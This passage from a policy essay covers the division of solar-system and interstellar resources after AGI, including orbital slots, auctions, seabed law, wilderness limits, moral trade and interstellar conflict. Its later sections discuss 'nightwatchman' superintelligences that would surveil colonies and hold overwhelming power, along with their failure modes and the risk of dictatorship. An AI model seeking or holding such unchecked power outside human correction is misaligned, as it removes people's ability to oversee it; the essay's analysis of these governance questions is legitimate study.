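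Governments have tried a version of this rule for satellites. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same point on the ground, but two satellites that use the same frequencies interfere if they are too close. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecoms, originally gave priority to the government that filed its plans first, and later filers had to work around them. Developing countries feared that the good positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above their territory, but other governments rejected the claim.

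The ITU's members settled on a compromise. A 1977 conference assigned positions and channels for television satellites to countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. In 1988 another conference guaranteed every member at least one position, in certain frequency bands, for a communications satellite covering its own territory. The other bands stayed first-come, first-served, as did lower orbits, where the large new constellations fly.

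The first-come part led to the kind of grab critics expect. Around 1990 Tonga, which had about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for sixteen positions. After other operators protested, it settled for six and leased them to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. Filing costs little, so the ITU now cancels claims that nobody puts to use within seven years, and it requires large constellations to launch in stages after that.

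The guaranteed part has lasted for decades, but many countries have never used their positions. Interference from other operators' later systems made some of the television allotments almost useless, and in 2019 the ITU's members let the affected countries apply for replacements.

Rich countries accepted the guarantees partly because these covered only a few bands. A similar deal for space could reserve a small part of the best solar orbits for latecomers and let others compete for the rest. The deal would need protection against gradual erosion and a rule against claims that exist only on paper. But an orbital position stays roughly as useful while its owner waits, and a reserved share of the Sun's light is worth little to a country whose rival is growing a thousandfold. A guaranteed share in a fast-growing economy should therefore pay out from the start.

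### Selling the resources and sharing the money

Auctions turn the waste of a race into income. In the two-country contest, each side uses up resources worth a quarter of the prize trying to get ahead. In an auction, the winner pays a seller, who can share out the money. Economists have long made this case for radio spectrum, and the United States has raised more than $200 billion since it began auctioning licences in 1994.

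Auctions raise little when one bidder is far ahead. Suppose an asteroid field is worth 1,000 to the country with the best robots and 10 to its nearest rival. In an open auction, the bidding would stop just above 10, and the public would get about 1% of the value. AGI could easily create such a gap. If two leading companies agreed not to bid against each other, the price would be lower still. Limits on how much one bidder may hold would help, and Forethought suggests laws to break up concentrations of power arising from natural monopolies in space.

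The seller could instead ask for a share of what the winner later produces. Royalties on sales would raise little from a colony that puts all its output into growth, so the royalty would have to be physical, such as one in every ten new solar collectors, with its power going to a common fund.

Alaska shows how such a fund can share income. The state invests part of its oil revenue and since 1982 has paid all eligible residents an equal dividend each year. The payments' popularity gives them some protection, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A world space fund would have much more money and no voters to hold it accountable, so the rules on who controls it would matter as much as the size of the royalty.

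### Common ownership and the deep seabed

Under common ownership, nobody owns the resource, and an authority licenses its use on everyone's behalf. The Moon Agreement takes this approach, and the Group of 77 developing countries has long favoured it in international negotiations. The best test of the idea is on the ocean floor, where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, cobalt and manganese.

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and puts its minerals under an International Seabed Authority. To divide them, the convention requires a company from a rich country to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The authority chooses one half and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. This works like one child cutting a cake and another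 choosing a piece, so the applicant has no reason to hide the better half.

The convention also limited production, obliged companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and required member states to help pay for the first mine. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. In 1994, before anyone had mined commercially, governments rewrote these parts. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory technology transfers, freed states from funding the Enterprise, and gave the largest economies more power to block decisions. Britain, Germany and Japan then joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

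The authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts. By mid-2025 its members had spent about a decade negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them, and the Enterprise had never mined anything. The reserved areas have been used, though mostly through foreign firms. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds rights in them through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company applied to mine an area overlapping the one covered by its contracts from the International Seabed Authority. The authority's secretary-general said that mining without its permission would break international law, and China also objected. The United States argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that it never accepted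 the rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A country that left the Outer Space Treaty could make the same argument about mining asteroids.

The 1994 changes show that states able to mine can force changes to the terms before there are any profits to share. The licensing dispute shows that even the rewritten terms did not restrain the most powerful of these states. Supporters of common ownership can reply that about 170 parties accepted the convention, making it much more successful than the Moon Agreement. But the convention faced no strong deadline, because nodules lie on the seabed for millions of years and nobody can use them to outgrow the rest of the world. If an asteroid authority took ten years to write its mining rules, the mining could be over by then.

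The paired-site rule is still worth copying. An operator could propose two asteroids, or two sets of solar orbits, and let an authority choose which to reserve. Countries without space factories could do little with the reserved half, so they would also need the right to have the operator develop it for them, perhaps for a fee paid out of that half's output.

### Leaving most of it alone

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that people use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. The other seven-eighths would be wilderness, which people could visit and study but not exploit.

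They choose an eighth because a society that stops to think at that point still has three doublings left, to a quarter, then a half, then everything. If the space economy grows by 3.5% a year, about the historical rate for iron, it doubles every 20 years. It would reach an eighth in about 400 years and then have 60 years to adjust before using everything. Moving outwards doesn't help much. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune would add about three doublings, or 60 years, and the distant Oort cloud of comets another four.

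Elvis and Milligan argue that the limit is generous, since an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is over a million times Earth's known reserves. They would measure use by mass in the asteroid belt and by surface area on planets and large moons. Light use in one place could offset heavy use in another, so a sector at 75% and a comparable one at 25% would count as 50% overall. Regulators could count each tonne mined on Ceres as two to steer miners elsewhere. Elvis and Milligan would rather leave such choices to negotiation than to a central authority, which they doubt could govern the whole solar system.

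An intelligence explosion would greatly shorten the warning period. A thousand-tonne seed that doubled every year would grow to an eighth of the belt in about 48 years and use up the rest in three more. If it doubled every month, using up the rest would take three months. To get 60 years of warning at one doubling a year, governments would have to set the limit at 1 ÷ 2⁶⁰ of the belt, or about two tonnes. A fixed limit could still work, but only if governments had a reliable way to stop at it. Elvis and Milligan say a society that could reliably stop could reasonably set their principle aside.

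The proposal also covers only solid bodies, not sunlight. They suspect an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is too little for a Dyson sphere, but they assume heavy structures. If half the belt could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with 28 grams of collector per square metre, an eighth could do so with 7 grams, about the weight of an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One country might therefore capture the Sun's output while respecting the wilderness rule.

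Other supporters want to protect particular places for their own sake. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed parks on Mars, where visitors would sterilise their suits, follow set routes and leave no waste. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) groups proposals like these under a "conservationist paradigm" and contrasts it with a constructivist one. It notes that supporters cite the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty to show that protection is feasible, though the Antarctic case is weak evidence for places where mining would be profitable.

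Critics can fairly ask why lifeless rock should stay unused if people, or digital minds, could live well on what it provides. The best answer is that untouched resources keep options open, which matters even if rocks have no value of their own. The seven-eighths could be the reserve for future generations, who could use it if they decided that wilderness mattered less than we thought. A reserve doesn't determine who gets the remaining eighth, so governments would have to combine it with another rule.

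### Trading claims

People who received equal claims wouldn't all want to keep them. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between people with different moral views that both sides think make the world better. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to space. In their example, most people hold ordinary moral views and would be content with an excellent society in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other reachable galaxies, each group comes very close to the best future it can imagine.

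Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of the solar system and half of a distant galaxy. Ana wants to live comfortably near Earth, so she values the whole solar system at 90 points and the whole galaxy at 10. Ben wants to fill the galaxy with happy people, so his values are the reverse. Each starts with 50 points. If Ana trades her half of the galaxy for Ben's half of the solar system, each has 90.

Trade can help even someone who starts with little. If Ben owned only a tenth of the solar system and a tenth of the galaxy, he would have 10 points and Ana 90. He could trade his tenth of the solar system for eight-tenths of the galaxy. He would give up 1 point and gain 72, while Ana would give up 8 and gain 9, leaving Ben with 81 points and Ana with 91. So MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a minority could get most of what it wants through trade. Trade also makes a modest share for everyone more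 valuable.

If Ben owned nothing, however, he would have nothing to trade, and Ana would keep the galaxy she has little use for. Trade therefore depends on a wide initial distribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that when only a few people hold power, the best moral views are less likely to be among theirs.

Trade also does little for people who want the same thing for incompatible purposes. If Ana wanted to fill the galaxy with monuments to one god and Ben wanted to fill it with monuments to another, neither could gain much by swapping. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to grow as people get richer. Once everyone's ordinary needs are met, more people may want resources without limit, including for selfish reasons such as collecting galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year,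 which is a reason to doubt that whoever buys the stars will use them generously.

Threats could do more damage than failed trades. Suppose Ana learns that Ben would count it as a 200-point loss if she filled her territory with suffering animals. She could demand everything he owns in return for not doing it, and he would be better off agreeing. If some people carried out their threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade had achieved, especially if suffering matters more than happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Majority rule is also dangerous, because voters could ban something that they barely care about but a minority values enormously.

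Some trades, like the bargain between the United States and China, are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* treats such deals as a kind of insurance. But people who sell that early may not understand what they are selling, and if AI has taken over most work, they could never earn it back. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests requiring sellers to show that they understand the deal and capping the fraction of future resources that anyone may stake.

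Under equal shares, those safeguards would let people trade their claims on distant galaxies but not their income from the solar system. Someone with no interest in the stars could swap her claim on a galaxy for better housing or medical care now. If she later regretted the sale, she would still have enough to live on.

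## Enforcing rules between distant star systems

Any rule for dividing the stars needs someone who can enforce it. Within the solar system, governments could do this much as they do now, since signals take minutes or hours and inspectors could follow within months or years. But people on Earth wouldn't see a violation at a star 100 light years away until 100 years after it happened. Police travelling at 80% of the speed of light would need another 125 years to get there. If the violators began with a thousand-tonne factory that doubled its mass every year, it would outweigh the Moon after about 56 years, some 170 years before the police arrived.

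News from other galaxies might never reach Earth. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years applies to messages as well as probes. A round trip must fit within that limit, so only settlers within half that distance could ever report to Earth. Halving a sphere's radius divides its volume by eight, so Earth would never hear from settlers in about seven-eighths of the galaxies it could reach.

Delay matters much more for some violations than for others. A civilisation that expects to last millions of years could wait two centuries to be compensated for a stolen asteroid, but it couldn't undo the release of a weapon that copies itself or an experiment that destroys everything around it.

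### Whether distant settlements would fight

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space makes catastrophe more likely. He counts long-range nuclear missiles as space weapons, and warns that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. He also argues that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would grow apart from Earth and act beyond its control.

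The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, applied this reasoning to space settlement in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would evolve differently, and would alter their own bodies and brains much faster than evolution could. Their languages, religions and politics would also diverge, until some groups could hardly understand each other's intentions or wondered whether the others were conscious. Each group would then arm itself out of fear, and its neighbours would mistake its defences for preparations to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

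On Earth, the usual remedy is a state strong enough to keep order, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks a state could not do this between distant stars. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and Earth would wait another 20 to hear that it had arrived. Deterrence would also fail, because a settlement with a huge number of neighbours might not know who had attacked it, and a powerful enough weapon could leave nobody to retaliate.

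The philosopher John Danaher points out in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that this argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolation would make war less likely, since settlements that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight over. Torres had considered whether trade or democracy might keep the peace and replied that nobody can guarantee distant settlements would have either, but Danaher's point doesn't depend on them.

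In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković argues that conquering other star systems wouldn't be worthwhile. Defenders would know their own system, have their industry nearby and be able to concentrate their forces, while attackers would have to bring everything across light years. Desperate defenders could also destroy what the attackers wanted, and billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. Ćirković also objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. Ćirković compares communication delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, and expects the serious problems to begin with delays of thousands of years. But messages crossed the Roman Empire in weeks or months, so the comparison works only for settlers who live far longer than we do.

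Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, can't conceive of a defence against a self-copying probe that studies its target and redesigns its weapons to match, though he says his is a minority view. He thinks defenders might have the advantage early on, but that attackers would gain it once civilisations could use the whole output of a star. Lukas Finnveden replied that an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a tiny spot, and that the target can move unpredictably. An attacker 100 light years away sees where a habitat was a century ago, and its beam takes another century to arrive. If the habitat had changed its speed by one millimetre per second in the meantime, it could be about 6,300 kilometres, roughly Earth's radius, from where the attacker expected.

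A planet can't dodge like this, and a missile could correct its course on the way. But defenders would have warning, because light from the launch would arrive before the missile. Over 100 light years, a missile travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive a year after that light, and one at 80% would arrive 25 years after it. Defending against fleets, beams and missiles therefore looks easier than attacking with them, and Torres's argument is weakest as a prediction of wars of conquest. It is stronger for weapons that spread by themselves and so need no aiming.

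### Catastrophes that spread

An asteroid that hits Earth does not harm Mars, so most disasters become less dangerous to humanity as people spread out. Stone worries about disasters that could spread to every settlement, wherever they began. One is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough disturbance might start a bubble of different physics that expands at the speed of light and destroys all matter in its path. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical dense material that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

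Stone guessed how likely each threat is to be physically possible and, if it is, how likely it would be to end a civilisation spread across a galaxy. The last column is the product of the two.

| Threat | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
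| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |

He also gives a 10% chance to each of several more speculative possibilities, such as time travel or a change in the constants of physics, and thinks he has probably listed fewer than half of the real dangers.

The first three rows depend mostly on attackers beating defenders, which Finnveden doubts. If we leave them out and treat the last two rows as independent, the chance that at least one of the two dangers is real is still 58%. But most of that comes from vacuum decay, and Finnveden points out that the survey behind Stone's 50% asked physicists whether vacuum decay was possible in principle. They thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone was persuaded by one respondent who thought sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything physics allows. Finnveden's counterexample is a black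 hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physics describes how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

If such a danger is real, the number of settlements matters a great deal. With n independent systems that each have a chance p of starting a catastrophe in a given century, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is one in a trillion per century for each system, and people have settled 100 billion systems. The chance that it happens in at least one system is then about 10% in one century and over 99% within 5,000 years. To keep the risk for the whole galaxy at 1% a century, each system's risk would have to be about one in ten trillion.

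In a comment on Stone's post, Ord combined this danger with the benefit of spreading out. In his model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle dead planets unless all of them fail in the same century. With n planets, the risk per century is roughly

0.1ⁿ + n ÷ 1,000,000.

The risk falls from 10% with one planet to 1% with two, and is lowest, at about seven in a million, with six. After that, each new planet adds more danger than it removes. With a million planets, Ord puts the risk at about 63% a century. He chose the numbers arbitrarily, but other numbers would also produce a best number of planets, beyond which further settlement makes everyone less safe. Six settlements would fit inside the solar system, where enforcement is still practical.

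Ord suspects that the number of separately governed systems matters more than the number of people. A well-run system can restrain even its most reckless citizens, but nobody can do the same to the most reckless system in an ungoverned galaxy.

Stone's argument has two limits. First, his conclusion that a catastrophe is practically certain eventually follows only if the risk in each system doesn't keep falling. Second, the expansion of space would protect the most distant settlers. Once people had reached a galaxy more than about 8.25 billion light years away, nothing that happened on Earth afterwards could affect them, not even a bubble moving at the speed of light. But reaching that distance would take more than ten billion years.

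### Whether good values would win anyway

Rules between star systems would need little enforcement if maturing civilisations converged on what is good. In another comment on Stone's post, Avi Parrack writes that anyone could then safely buy a probe and start a new society. He doubts that civilisations would converge, because some groups would spend part of their resources on art and cathedrals while others spent everything on growth, and over long periods those devoted to growth would come to hold more.

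Ćirković is more hopeful because he expects civilisations that have left biology behind to lose the aggression and territorial instincts that natural selection produced. But another of his arguments supports Parrack. He says an intelligence that wanted only paperclips would lose out to one that wanted only spaceships, so meaningless goals would tend to die out. The same competition could also eliminate a society that wanted happiness and leave the spaceship builders in charge. A society may avoid this by fixing its values before it spreads, but then planning would protect those values rather than competition.

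Parrack had long opposed strong space governance for fear of tyranny. He changed his mind partly because he thinks easy defence could make things worse. If defences were too strong to break through, a system could torture its inhabitants for millennia and no other system could stop it.

### The nightwatchman

Stone ended his post by listing what a government would need to prevent catastrophes that spread. It would have to travel with settlers or ahead of them, know every route to disaster, see everyone following one, and have the power to stop them. He admitted that this basically describes God, or at least a superintelligence, and proposed banning interstellar travel until somebody solved the problem.

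Two readers, Buck and Finnveden, suggested sending AI monitors along with the settlers. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposed a similar idea, a night-watchman superintelligence, and its author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been working on much the same thing in 2022. A supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A* mentions in passing that every settling probe might carry such an AI to stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others.

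Delaney and Taylor developed that remark into a full proposal, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, which Forethought published in August 2026. They take the name from Nozick's nightwatchman state, which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. They use "galactic anarchy" to mean a future in which anyone may leave, settle and set up whatever government they like.

Delaney and Taylor argue that punishment can't work between distant star systems. It would be slow, since neighbours might take millions of years to learn that an aggressor had conquered a galaxy, and each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences than fight a distant war. Even if defence were easy, a single rogue system could still race wastefully for resources, cause a catastrophe that spread, or create astronomical amounts of suffering behind its own defences. Any one system might be very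 unlikely to do so, but Delaney and Taylor think it becomes inevitable across billions of galaxies whose cultures slowly drift apart. They conclude that somebody has to prevent violations on the spot.

Suppose a probe leaves the solar system in 2200 for a star 100 light years away, travelling at 80% of the speed of light and carrying a nightwatchman along with its building machines. When it arrives in 2325, the machines start mining, and the nightwatchman has to secure overwhelming power over the colony before anyone else can. If settlers could defeat it, those most determined to break the rules would be the first to try.

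The nightwatchman also has to keep that power as the colony grows. If it began with nine-tenths of the colony's machinery and added none, it would have less than a hundredth after the settlers' machinery had doubled ten times. So it must either build up its own forces or keep watch over everyone else's. It also has to make sure that every new superintelligence the settlers create either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.

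The settlers otherwise run their own affairs and may choose any religion, economy or constitution. Suppose that in 2400 a group starts building a machine that could trigger vacuum decay. The nightwatchman detects the project and stops it that year. Without a nightwatchman, Earth would learn of the machine in 2500, and ships sent at the same 80% of light speed would arrive in 2625.

When other settlers want to move on to new stars, the nightwatchman lets their probes leave only if each one carries a copy of it and obeys any limits on wasteful racing. If every settled system founded one more in each generation, the copies would reach 100 billion systems in about 37 generations. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people at different stars, making moral trades possible between parties who couldn't otherwise check on each other. Delaney and Taylor suggest, more tentatively,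 that it could collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

People would have to ban interstellar travel until they had designed the nightwatchman and agreed on its rules. Delaney and Taylor would consider waiting even longer, until technology is close to its limits and people know which dangers to guard against. Stone thinks people could correct an early mistake if the first probes were slow, because faster ones sent later could catch up.

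### Testing the proposal

Delaney and Taylor accept that launching the probes would lock in a set of rules. If the rules were too broad, they could block moral progress, and if they were too narrow or too easy to change, rogue groups would find ways around them. Delaney and Taylor want legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, for example by a vote of everyone. That would be slow even for our example colony. If Earth proposed a new rule in 2350, the colony would hear of it in 2450, its votes would reach Earth in 2550, and the result would reach the colony in 2650. A vote would be impossible across most of the reachable universe, because the ballots could never reach Earth. Each galaxy or group of galaxies would have to govern its own nightwatchmen, and their rules could drift apart, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

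They also worry that a fault shared by every nightwatchman could doom every colony. Using different designs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one design is faulty. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If every colony carried the same design, there would be a 1% chance that all of them failed. If 100 designs each guarded a hundredth of the colonies, there would be a 63% chance that at least one design was flawed, and one failure is enough to start a catastrophe that spreads. A better option might be to put three different designs in every colony and let any two overrule the third. If their flaws were independent, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03%, but the flaws might not be independent if engineers built all three by similar methods.

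The amount of surveillance would depend on the rule.

| Rule | What the nightwatchman would have to watch | Damage if it missed a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Don't seize other systems | Launch sites and large power supplies | Mostly to neighbours, who could defend themselves |
| Don't waste resources by racing | Launches and the energy they use | Some lost resources |
| Don't risk destroying the universe | Large facilities and dangerous research | Everything within reach |
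| Don't create astronomical suffering | What computers are running | Terrible, but mostly inside one system |

Delaney and Taylor say the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility, but they think it could be lax about lesser matters such as taxes. The rule against suffering would be the most intrusive. A computer running miserable minds might look the same from outside as one running happy minds, so the nightwatchman would have to inspect what computers were doing. It would also need to judge which digital minds can suffer, which nobody can do now. People who value privacy could reasonably object to this rule while accepting the others.

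Delaney and Taylor say they would support a nightwatchman if there were proof that it would enforce only its narrow code, and would probably oppose it otherwise. They wouldn't trust any present government with such power, because tools built to find terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. But they think provably secure AI will probably be possible eventually.

Programmers have done something similar on a small scale. It took about 20 person-years to prove that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Superintelligent programmers could presumably do much larger proofs. But such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and nobody can yet write a precise specification for "don't create astronomical suffering".

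A narrow code also conflicts with the need to guard against unknown dangers. If Stone has listed fewer than half of the possible catastrophes, a nightwatchman that enforced only a fixed list would miss the rest. Delaney and Taylor want news of a new danger sent to every nightwatchman, but a colony 100 light years away might make the same discovery before the warning arrived. A nightwatchman allowed to forbid whatever it judged too dangerous could respond in time, but its code would no longer be narrow. Waiting until technology is nearly mature would ease this problem, if people could tell when that was.

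Delaney and Taylor suggest limiting the nightwatchmen's power by having them switch themselves off once people have settled every star they can reach, ideally after groups of galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. They think most lives might be lived after that, in which case few people would ever live under surveillance. But a reader of Stone's post estimates that our own group of galaxies won't be isolated for another 100 to 150 billion years, a very long time to trust the nightwatchmen. Delaney and Taylor also acknowledge that switching them off would end their protection against suffering.

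Readers have raised concerns about the power of a night-watchman superintelligence and about its lack of testing. One critic objected that a body with a monopoly on force, control over access to space and enough surveillance to prevent its own overthrow would be alarmingly close to a global dictatorship, and preferred to speed up defensive technology instead. The worry about dictatorship is strongest on Earth, where people would give up freedoms they already have and rivals could capture the system. It is weaker at an empty star, but the night-watchman's designers would still be on Earth, and whoever controlled them could write the rules for everyone who left.

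A reader of Delaney and Taylor's proposal suggested increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time, and checking what went wrong after each step, before anyone left the solar system. Going from today's energy production to the Sun's total output would take about 13 steps. Settlers on distant asteroids could also agree to hold back their messages for years, to find out how nightwatchmen behave when nobody can correct them. Such tests seem a sensible condition for any launch, though none could last as long as the journey to another galaxy.

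### Other ways to settle the stars, or not

The safest way to keep human-made catastrophes from spreading is never to leave the solar system. Governments would have to prevent launches from only one place, and several settlements around the Sun would still protect people from asteroids and other local disasters. But a ban would give up nearly all the resources anyone could ever use. It would also have to last forever and would need much of the surveillance that people dislike in the nightwatchman. Ćirković argues that if aliens exist, staying at home would leave the galaxy to them, and any catastrophe they started could still reach us. He also thinks Torres's fear of diversity would justify suppressing it on Earth, since people could modify their minds and bodies without going anywhere. This second argument weakens a case for a ban based on Torres's reasoning, but not one based on Stone's,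 which doesn't depend on diversity being bad.

Governments could instead let only trusted parties settle, but that trust would have to last much longer than the people who earned it. If only one in a billion trusted settlements went wrong, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would still have 100 rogue ones. Ord suggests limiting what settlements can do, which avoids relying on trust. Settlements might contain no people and only collect energy, or hold people who live happily with simple technology or inside virtual worlds that give them no way to affect anything outside. These settlements would be much easier to guard, but machines would have to maintain the limits, so somebody would still need to design machines that nobody could corrupt. People who wanted to govern themselves and explore would also lose their main reason to go.

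Unrestricted settlement allows the most freedom and needs no one to enforce rules. It would be a reasonable choice if attackers couldn't beat defenders, catastrophes couldn't spread, and good values usually won. Some of Stone's readers suggest that very advanced civilisations might predict each other well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages, an idea called acausal trade. Stone doubts that anyone should rely on it, and settlers who left before superintelligence arrived probably couldn't cooperate this way.

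A nightwatchman is the better option if settlers can start a catastrophe that spreads and people can prove that the nightwatchman's powers are narrow. If settlers can start such a catastrophe but people can't prove this, staying within the solar system or sending out machines without people would be safer. Physicists may eventually show that nobody can trigger vacuum decay or anything like it. The best remaining reason for a nightwatchman would then be to prevent extreme suffering, and the rule against such suffering is the one that requires it to look inside every computer.

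## Getting rules adopted: instruments, venues and first steps

Every rule discussed so far, from a tonnage limit on lunar ice to a nightwatchman on each probe, needs governments to adopt it. They could write a new treaty, agree on what the existing one means, sign accords country by country, put conditions in national licences, or include space in a wider settlement on superintelligence.

### Five instruments compared

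A new treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and it came into force sixteen months later. Each wanted to stop the other from claiming the Moon, and neither could yet reach it. The Moon Agreement took about twelve years to come into force and the law of the sea convention more than twenty, because both dealt with resources that some governments expected to exploit. An American president also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, which is one reason recent administrations have preferred other routes.

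States can agree on what the existing treaty means without ratifying anything new. In 1996, after about eight years of talks, the General Assembly adopted a declaration on the promise in Article I to use space for the benefit of all countries. It left each state free to decide how to cooperate, so developing countries got no money from it. The COPUOS talks on appropriation could end the same way. A government that later changed its mind could reinterpret the words without withdrawing from anything.

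Accords are much faster. The first countries signed the Artemis Accords five months after NASA announced its plan for them. *Outsourcing the final frontier* counts 67 signatories by mid-2026. The sponsor writes most of the text and newcomers accept it, which saves years of negotiation but gives rivals little reason to join. Any signatory can stop following the Accords at any time.

National licensing needs only one government. Congress took about six months to pass the 2015 act that lets Americans own what they mine in space, but that act gave companies something they wanted. The act also told the Obama administration to propose a way of supervising new kinds of missions, and Congress and three administrations failed to agree on one. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes a bill that almost passed in 2018 and another attempt that stalled in 2023.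 Much of the dispute was about whether the Commerce or the Transportation Department should be in charge.

Rules for space could also be part of a larger bargain. Forethought thinks governments might divide up other star systems while negotiating the world order after superintelligence, perhaps because AI advisers had told heads of state how valuable those systems were. The nearest precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in two and a half years and which barred them from deploying missile defences in space. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and the interceptors planned for Golden Dome would have violated the treaty.

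| Instrument | Who must agree | Time taken before | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Every state it will bind | 16 months (Outer Space Treaty) to 21 years (law of the sea) | One year's notice, in the Outer Space Treaty |
| Shared interpretation | In practice, every member of COPUOS | About 8 years (1996 declaration) | A government starts reading the text differently |
| Accords | Each signatory, separately | 5 months (Artemis Accords) | A signatory stops following them |
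| National licensing | One legislature | 6 months for mining rights; 11 years so far for supervision | A new law, or looser rules under the old one |
| Wider settlement | At least the United States and China | 2.5 years (missile defence treaty) | Six months' notice, in that treaty |

Licensing looks like the best place to start, because American companies launch most of the world's satellites and the United States could act alone. But current American policy is moving towards fewer conditions.

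### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to find a way to authorise new kinds of missions. The department designed a Space Commerce Certification, under which the relevant agencies jointly review a single application from a company. The company must still get any licences it needs from the FAA and the FCC. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2026 that the scheme rests on a "presumption of approval". Officials have considered including mining, according to Mondaq's *The US Office Of Space Commerce Seeks Industry Feedback*. The department invited companies to apply for a trial of the scheme by 5 October. Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) says that the trial is voluntary and that its certificates have no direct legal effect.

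Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* criticises the legal reasoning behind the scheme. The department skips the public rule-making that American law normally requires because it calls the scheme voluntary. But it also says the scheme is for activities that existing rules don't cover, so a company planning such a mission may have no alternative to it. *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* (Swope, 2026) warns that the scheme may increase the paperwork it was meant to cut.

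Other agencies are also trying to speed things up. A new presidential policy aims for American ranges to support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. On 5 November, the US Department of Transportation announced four changes to launch rules and promised a major overhaul in 2027 (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*). Twenty days later, the FCC approved SpaceX's million-satellite Starmind constellation.

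Opponents of Starmind mostly raised problems in Earth orbit. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the licence, citing collisions and the disposal of dead satellites. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports more than 1,500 public comments. SpaceX had a much larger goal. Its application, quoted in CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, called orbital data centres the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star. The FCC deals with radio spectrum and debris, and no American agency clearly has the job of considering whether a company should capture the Sun's output.

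The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has connected space with advanced AI. In Wall's *Green light for Starmind* (2026), he describes data centres as essential to American leadership in "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. But he was talking about where to put computers, a much narrower subject than what AI might build in space and who would own it. The United Nations talks on space resources have centred on mining, safety zones and benefit sharing.

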